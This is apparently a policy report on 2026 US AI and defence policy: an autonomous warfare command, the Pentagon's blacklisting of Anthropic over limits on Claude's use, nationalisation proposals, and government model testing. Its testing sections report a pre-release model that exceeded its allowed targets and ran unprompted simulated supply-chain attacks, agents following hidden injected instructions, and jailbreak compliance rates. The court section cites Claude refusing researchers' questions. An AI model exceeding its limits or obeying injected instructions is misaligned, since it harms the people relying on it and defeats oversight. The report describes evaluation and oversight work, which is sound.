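In June 2026, before Hegseth announced the idea, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in its version of the annual defence bill, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026). The committee's command would have its own budget line and career paths, but more limited purchasing powers than Hegseth wants.

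Newsinfo put the planned funding at $54.6 billion, within the budget of an existing Pentagon group for autonomous warfare. That is nearly 0.2% of national output, a little under half the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. But the funding depended on a special budget bill that Republicans could pass by a simple majority in the Senate. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the bill's passage was in doubt. By late November the $350 billion bill appeared to have reached a dead end, and Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January.

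Hegseth's department has kept planning, and on 3 December it published a memo with milestones for the command. These include choosing a commander for Trump to nominate by early January and working with Congress that month on the purchasing powers. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as weak.

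West's office has meanwhile been buying and delivering equipment under its existing powers. In 2026 it sent Central Command more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 systems for stopping enemy drones, worth $782 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. In September a task force under the office signed ten contracts for protecting defence sites in the United States against drones. The contracts are worth up to $4.15 billion, but the government may spend much less.

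### Cheap weapons and fast buying

Hegseth's first argument for these plans is that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," as quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A drone that works in March may be useless by June because the enemy has learned to jam it, and a process that takes years to choose a drone will then deliver an obsolete one. This is why Hegseth said that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt", and that no single type of drone wins wars.

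Cost is also a factor. Hegseth wants a "high-low mix" of expensive precision weapons and large numbers of cheap ones. Newsinfo puts the price of LUCAS, an American attack drone similar to Iran's Shahed, at $20,000 to $50,000. A hundred of them would cost $2 million to $5 million, roughly the price of one modern Patriot interceptor. In its war with Iran, the United States has used hundreds of expensive interceptors against cheap drones, which have still killed American troops, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*.

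The case for cheap weapons and faster buying is strong, but the case for a separate command is weaker, because the services could also buy cheap drones quickly if Congress and the Pentagon let them. Hegseth's best reason for a new command is that the services have been slow or inconsistent. For example, the Army ordered a unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to go back to being ordinary infantry, and lawmakers from both parties asked why.

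Mark Cansian of CSIS, cited by Newsinfo, countered that "drone" covers everything from a $500 quadcopter to a $150 million surveillance aircraft. The services use drones for different jobs, and he thought friction with a single command was inevitable.

### Contractors as planners, and buyers as testers

Most criticism of Meridian concerns its directors. Turse (2026) argued in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, an article in The Intercept, that Hegseth had put weapons makers in charge of planning the military's future. SpaceX launches much of the country's national security payload. Anduril sells the Pentagon interceptors, rocket motors and autonomous weapons, and is one of two companies building the Air Force's new drone fighters. xAI supplies a model for GenAI.mil. If Meridian recommends more spending on autonomy, space or AI, a director's company could bid for the work.

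The directors cannot award contracts, and people who build such weapons know things about them that officials do not. Groves took a similar risk in 1942, when he had DuPont, a future contractor, help review his plan. But Groves wanted help with a weapon the government had already chosen. Meridian's directors will suggest what the government should want, which gives a contractor more influence. Publishing most of the report will help outsiders spot self-interested advice, unless the recommendations that matter are in the classified annex.

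Critics of AUTOWARCOM are concerned about oversight of its purchases. One former defence official told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a spending watchdog, said the command's purpose was to cut out oversight by sending untested autonomous weapons into combat. Hegseth had said, more cautiously, that the Pentagon would test such weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat.

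West and Strasiser promised in their letter that "evidence will decide outcomes". Combat does give evidence that no test range can, since a drone that performs well against a friendly jamming team may fail against a real enemy. But battles are poor experiments because nobody can repeat one under the same conditions, reports from the front are often incomplete, and a weapon that attacks the wrong target does harm before anybody learns of the fault.

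The same organisation would also choose the weapons, use them and decide whether they worked. The Senate's version of the command would have the power to run its own operational tests, which would be self-evaluation by the buyer rather than the developer. A commander whose troops depend on a drone has good reason to find out if it is unreliable, but less reason to look for dangers to other people or to tell Congress that an expensive programme has failed.

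### One goal, one budget, one commander, and secrecy

Unlike the Manhattan Project, no current programme combines a single goal, dedicated funding, an officer in charge and a high degree of secrecy.

| | Genesis Mission | Project Meridian | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 33 challenges, plus doubling research productivity | A report on future weapons | Many kinds of autonomous weapon, in a different mix for each region |
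| Dedicated budget | Mostly pledges | None announced | $54.6 billion planned, tied to a stalled bill |
| Central command | Energy Department leads, other agencies keep their own programmes | Three directors with no power to buy | One commander, but the services would keep most purchasing |
| Secrecy | Awards are public | Public report, classified annex | Plans are public |

The Pentagon's seven priority projects of January 2026 fall short of a Manhattan Project in similar ways. Each has a leader, but they have no common goal and are not secret, since Hegseth published the list.

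AUTOWARCOM would come closest to the Manhattan Project if Congress gave it the money and powers Hegseth wants, since its planned budget is on a wartime scale and one officer would be in charge. But Groves had finished his task once the bombs worked. West and Strasiser describe their command as a system "whose main product is adaptation", in the letter quoted by The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*, so its work could never be finished. That is reasonable for drones, which change every few months, but it gives Congress no clear point at which to ask whether the money has bought what Hegseth promised.

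Congress knows what it is paying for, unlike in 1944, when most members voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing what the money was for. In 2026, both chambers reviewed and rejected the funding request for the Genesis Mission's main office, and lawmakers are still debating whether to fund AUTOWARCOM.

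## Government pressure on private AI companies and the nationalisation debate

The Genesis Mission and the planned drone command both depend on money from Congress. Officials can also steer private AI companies through contracts and legal threats, which need no new budget. The Pentagon tried this with Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute over how the armed forces could use the company's AI model, Claude.

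### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which drew on months of emails between the two sides.

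In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's website for commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include a similar clause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also objected to surveillance, arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An agency might lawfully hold millions of people's location records and public posts, but have analysts with time to study only a few people. A model could write a profile of everyone without the agency breaking any law that limits data collection.

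The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local radio station. The two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule out these uses. Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that their concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold "any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, later said that Anthropic had expected the department to phone the company in real time if it needed an exception, which would be impractical for a commander under attack.

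Anthropic had little power to enforce its limits on how the Pentagon used Claude. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The restrictions would have worked only if officials kept to the contract.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which normally puts government orders ahead of other customers', to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

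Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an approval role in military operations and of being "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

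OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the protections in that deal "safety theater".

More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had. They said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even as a tool for writing software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But customers had already read Hegseth's post, and many would avoid a supplier the government had denounced, whatever the law required.

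### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, while the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person".

In California, Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had read the first law too broadly. By then the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

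The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, took the opposite view. In April it declined to suspend the label after weighing the harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September.

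The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under the 2018 law without intending harm. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it was enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges pointed to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to a complaint that Anthropic had objected to a planned operation. Lin had looked at what appear to be the same two incidents. In the first, the researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had raised a question with another supplier, and Amodei had then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

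The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ, but also because they saw the government's motive differently. Lin thought the government was retaliating for criticism. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington majority thought the government was reacting to a refused contract term, and treated its failure to follow the required procedure as harmless. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 law as requiring bad intent too.

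The Pentagon's concern about unpredictability is reasonable, because no set of tests can show every situation in which a model will refuse an order, and a company that retrains its model could add new refusals without meaning to. But this is true of every developer's models, so the same reasoning would let officials exclude any of them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

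On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, Biden's director of national intelligence. They argued that no company could promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a ban. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

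The petition still appeared to be pending at the start of December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts under the 2018 law, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

### Control without ownership

Writers on soft nationalisation expect officials to choose from many powers and to use stronger ones as they worry more about national security. The American government has already used several of these powers.

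| Power | Use so far |
|---|---|
| Contracts | The Pentagon buys from several developers and has required "any lawful use" terms since January 2026 |
| Security clearances | The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work |
| Compulsory reporting | Biden required safety test results from 2023, and Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| Limits on customers | Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China |
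| Exclusion from government business | Trump and Hegseth applied it to Anthropic, and one court has blocked part of it |
| Compulsory orders | Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act but did not use it |
| Licences for large training runs | No sign of federal use |
| Government-appointed directors or managers | No sign of use on AI developers, though the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 |
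| Merging developers into a federal agency | No sign of use |

Contracts and clearances give the government leverage partly because companies want them. Once a developer has built a special version of its model and won a clearance, it has something to lose, so the government can ask for more. Fortune's AI editor thought that using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production.

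The dispute also showed the limits of this kind of control, because the Pentagon did not get Claude on the terms it demanded. It could turn to other suppliers, but Phillip Torrone, managing director of the electronics company Adafruit, thought that OpenAI's contract contained the same two restrictions in different words. Amodei's view that OpenAI's protections were for show contradicts this.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology, which made it hard to keep punishing the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. It briefed several agencies and gave some of them access, and journalists reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model.

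### Calls for full public control

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, raised full nationalisation while answering questions on X the weekend after Hegseth's deadline. He said it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, which summarises an article from The New Stack. He did not think this was very likely on the current path and called for a close partnership instead. Several writers had already drawn up detailed plans for such a project, but Altman did not say which arrangement he had in mind.

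In the same session, a user asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said no, because "we control which models we deploy". Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the company may keep this control only as long as the government allows it.

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned that if Silicon Valley took away everyone's office jobs and also let down the military, it should expect the government to nationalise its technology. Palantir sells software to the armed forces and benefits when other companies cooperate with them, so the warning was also in his company's interest. He may still be right about the politics, because a company that the public blames for unemployment would have few defenders if the government moved against it.

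The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for nearly opposite reasons. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) argues that a few very rich men control a "weapon of mass destruction" that is becoming part of the national security system. Some of the companies' researchers say that AI could kill everyone, and outsiders can't tell whether this is a real danger or advertising. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. After readers mistook the idea for a bailout, he acknowledged that France had paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, and said that AI's owners should get nothing.

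American law would make it very difficult to nationalise an AI company. The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and the Defense Production Act does not clearly allow it to take over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no law had authorised it. Congress could pass a law to buy the AI companies, but the cost would be enormous.

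### Who should command advanced AI

Opponents of company control argue that nobody elected the people who run AI developers. Hegseth said that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, whose staff reportedly worked on the 2024 draft order, makes a more moderate case. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that one supplying essential military AI should not keep control over lawful uses of it. A company's restrictions can also change whenever its leaders do, and Anthropic gave up most of its own during the negotiations.

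The opposite fear is that a president could command advanced AI with few checks. Governments need people to carry out their orders, and people can refuse or report what they have seen. Using AI to watch citizens or choose targets would require far fewer people, so a president who gave an illegal order would meet less resistance. In an essay published in January 2026, Amodei warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and wanted democracies to set firm limits on their own use of AI. There is some evidence for his concern in the dispute itself, since Trump and Hegseth cut a large company off from federal business in less than two hours, and undoing part of their decision took months of litigation.

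Trump and Hegseth regard elections and existing law as sufficient safeguards, and buying from several developers limits any one company's power over the armed forces. But the Pentagon partly decides what the law allows. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the department's own directive, and if Hegseth loosened it in the update Trump has ordered, "all lawful uses" would include more uses of these weapons.

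Those who fear the executive more propose limits that it could not change by itself. Anthropic wanted its two limits written into its contract. Almost 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The 17 former officials wanted agencies to identify a specific threat, consider less drastic measures and record their reasons before banning a supplier.

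Anthropic has also backed a draft bill that would let regulators block the release of very dangerous models. Ackerman objects to its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which he reads as permission to cause anything less. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. His broader complaint, that a company is helping to decide when regulators may stop it, is harder to answer.

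Public ownership would take control of AI models away from unelected executives. But, like a state AGI programme under the president's command, it would increase the danger of government misuse. Without new checks, the models would pass to the same officials who wanted Claude without restrictions.

Congress could partly meet both objections by passing legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The limits would bind every agency and supplier, and neither a president nor a chief executive could drop them alone. Somebody outside the executive branch would still need access to secret systems to check that officials were obeying. Anthropic did not have that access under its contract, even though it built the model.

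## Government testing of AI models

Industry-led evaluators would take over work that the US government has done on a small scale since late 2023. Officials have tested dozens of frontier models, including some that developers never released. They have nearly always needed the developer's permission. The office that does most of the testing has changed its name twice and lost three directors.

### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

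President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act's power to demand information from companies. Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run and how they protected the model's weights. They also had to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

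The order did not let officials run their own tests or block a release. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to develop its own tests, placing it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. According to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, the institute's first head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, and more than 200 universities, unions, companies and other organisations joined a consortium to help the institute.

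Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test their models before release. The companies signed voluntarily, and the agreements were separate from Biden's reporting rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover the other frontier developers.

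The institute also brought in people with secret knowledge through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which joined its staff with experts from the Energy Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others. A tester at NIST might not know whether a model's answer about nuclear materials is dangerously accurate, but someone from a weapons laboratory would. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

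### From safety institute to CAISI

When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, developers no longer had to report their test results, but the two testing agreements remained in effect. Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February, and CNA's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves role* described the institute's direction as undecided.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security", and told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for foreign influence in other countries' AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, according to Broadband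 Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main contact in the government. Its instructions to resist foreign rules could make it look less independent, even if its tests stay the same.

CAISI's best-known published evaluation compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. In one test, staff hid instructions in material that an AI agent was reading, to see whether it would follow them instead of doing its user's task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents running American frontier models. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with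 8% for the American models. The differences are large, but CAISI's job includes promoting American AI. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission to run the tests, because anyone can download the models' weights.

CAISI needs an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased American model. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, having already renegotiated its two older ones to match Trump's policies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the agreements cover all five major American developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

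That is good access for a tester, but CAISI gets only $10 million a year and has lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director and pushed him out after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to the company, which was then in its dispute with the Pentagon. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

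CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Scale, the data company, did publish a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI. The test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a particular substance. About 30 frontier models got roughly half of them right and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had classified a question as potentially dangerous. The partnership gives CAISI a test it might not have been able to afford, but Scale also sells its services to the developers whose models it scored.

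By October 2026 the administration had changed the name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its own offices, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics feared that political staff could soften or suppress findings. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but outsiders would have trouble noticing softened or suppressed findings because the centre has stopped publishing.

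### The order Trump cancelled and the one he signed

Anthropic's Mythos model made the White House more interested in testing, because hacking was a threat that officials who disliked "AI safety" could take seriously. In early May 2026 the administration floated compulsory review before release, which some officials compared to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. The administration soon backed away from the proposal.

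The draft order that followed made review voluntary. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the text let developers give the government access "for a period of up to 90 days" before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. So 90 days was a maximum, and the period ended at the first limited release, which could come well before the public one. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* reported instead that developers would share models at least 90 days before public release.

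Trump called off the signing of the order on 21 May. The Washington Times (2026) named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks as reported opponents, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. Companies reportedly worried that a long review would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments that run their own tests. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

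On 2 June Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days. It also added a requirement to consult the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI. But the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber agency. These agencies protect banks, military networks and public services from hackers, and hacking is the only AI ability the order tells them to measure. The order would not cover a model that was harmless to computer networks but could help someone make a biological weapon, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

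The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies. If several companies scan the same widely used program with powerful models, they may all find the same flaw and report it separately to the few volunteers who maintain the program. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which need patching first. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for it in its 2027 budget request.

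### What companies have to do

For the testing scheme, officials had 60 days to write a set of classified hacking tests and agree a voluntary framework with developers. The order describes three things a developer would be able to do:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability passes a threshold. The NSA's director decides.
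2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
3. Help the government choose those partners.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking a rule or facing a penalty. The order also rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models. It does not stop a developer that takes part from releasing a model after an alarming result. The Congressional Research Service listed possible gaps: important developers might not take part, the threshold might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers.

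A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day, and reportedly OpenAI and Google too. It had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

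Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers could train a model on published questions, which would make its score meaningless, and hackers could use a detailed list of hacking tasks. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who has signed up or how the government chooses trusted partners. The choice of partners matters commercially, since a bank with early access to a powerful model can fix its systems before its competitors do.

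The NSA's director sets the threshold and also decides which models pass it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that nobody outside would be able to catch a mistake. She proposes giving the assessment to research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government, have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

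The government's other powers may also affect how voluntary the testing is in practice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that the government had told it to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. Officials were apparently worried about a way round the safeguards on Fable 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

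This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It gives developers a reason to cooperate with testers, because officials who already know a model may be less likely to panic about it. It could also discourage cooperation, because a company that hands over an unprotected model gives officials evidence they could use to restrict it, under criteria the company has never seen.

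### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget, which would put it near $80 million a year. Like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with developers, since no British law requires them to hand over their models. But it publishes much more than CAISI, so outsiders can see what a well-funded government tester can find.

Some of UK AISI's most useful results come from cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks built for practising attacks. One range copies a company's network, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 its testers gave an early version of Mythos ten attempts. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model finished the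 whole attack in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The range was easier to attack than a real company's network because it had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos could carry out a long, multi-step attack on a weakly defended network, but it is much weaker evidence that Mythos could breach a bank with a good security team.

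The second finding concerns unprompted attacks. In September 2026, UK AISI reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had supplied before release, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The testers ran it in a simulation and limited which targets it could attack. In 29.2% of runs, Astra went outside those limits without being told to and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

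No real system was harmed, and ordinary customers get Astra with the filters on. The comparison between the two models is still worrying, because filters that stop a user's request for an attack may not stop a model that starts one on its own while doing legitimate work. A test that scored only the finished task could miss such an attack. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, gave the Associated Press a simpler example. If an AI agent books the right flight, a tester who checks only the booking will not see a serious mistake it made along the way.

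UK AISI published the Astra result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the findings earlier, but the organisations already using Astra could not have read them before adopting it.

The British institute also studies dangers that Trump's June order leaves out. Researchers there and at Oxford found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money (Hackenburg et al., 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

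### Legal duties in Europe and the American states

The European Union has gone furthest in making testing compulsory. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must do the first round of testing itself, as under Biden, including trying to break the model's safeguards, and must reduce the dangers it finds.

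Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing access.

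CAISI and UK AISI lack this power, but it has limits. The Commission does not approve models before release, so a dangerous one could be in use for months before an evaluation finished. It also has to find qualified evaluators, and relies partly on a consortium of outside testers. The power is only four months old. The largest developers are American, so using it against one would probably cause a dispute with the Trump administration, which has told CAISI to guard against this kind of foreign regulation.

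California and Illinois rely on disclosure and audits instead of testing by officials. California's frontier model law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, and report serious incidents to the state. Unlike an evaluator, an auditor can check a company's compliance without testing the model. The auditor might confirm that the company ran every hacking test in its published plan, but if the plan is weak, the company can pass the audit with a dangerous model.

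Audits suit a state government because it can require them without having its own laboratory or experts on nerve agents. The quality of the audits depends on who the auditors are and who pays them, a problem that private evaluators also face.

### What an industry body could replace

Government testers have two advantages that companies would struggle to copy. They can use secret knowledge that agencies such as the NSA could not fully share with an industry association, and they do not lose revenue when a model fails a test. CAISI is less independent than this suggests, because it has been instructed to support American industry and reportedly now answers to the White House. But a political motive at least differs from a commercial one, and a mix of testers with different motives is harder to fool than a single tester.

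The main weakness of government testing is access to models. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers and can't compel those who don't sign. An industry body could in principle do better by making testing a condition of membership, but developers could refuse to join, or could leave. Only a law can compel developers who don't agree to testing, and the European one has barely been used.

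CAISI's shortages of staff and money are easier to fix, because Congress could multiply the centre's budget by eight and still spend less than $100 million a year. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies could also fund an industry body without waiting for Congress, and that body could offer researchers salaries the civil service can't match.

The political reversals are a stronger argument for moving some of the work out of government. In three years American developers have gone from a legal duty to report, to no duty, to a proposal for compulsory review, to a voluntary scheme whose terms are secret. A private body would not have to change its name or director whenever White House policy changed. Congress could give CAISI some of the same stability. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,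 to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre by order but could still choose its leaders, and developers could still refuse it access.

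## Industry bodies that evaluate models and secure systems

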